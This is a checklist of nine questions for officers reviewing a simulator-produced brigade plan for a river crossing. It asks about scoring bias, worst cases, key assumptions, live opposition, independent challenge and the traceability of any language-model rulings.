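1. Who or what scored the plan, and how many alternatives did it beat? If one simulator both chose the plan and scored it, assume the score is too high.
2. How did the planner do in its worst unseen scenario? An average, or the best tool's score, can't answer this.
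3. Which assumption would sink the plan if it were wrong? Someone should have varied it across the whole range that the intelligence officer considers plausible.
4. Did the enemy in the tests react, and who played it? A plan that has met only a scripted Red has hardly faced an opponent.
5. Has an officer with no stake in the plan tried to beat it? If there is time for only one more test, choose this one, because a person can bring in something that the simulator leaves out.
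6. What was the planner not told? Check the weather, the state of the roads and any report that arrived after the planner started work.
7. Can the troops do it? Ask the officer who runs the ferry how long loading takes at night.
8. If a language model helped to judge the outcome, can someone trace each important ruling to a rule? If not, leave that result out of the decision.
9. What would show that the plan is failing, and how late can the brigade still change it? For the southern crossing, that means checking on Red's reserve before hour 12.
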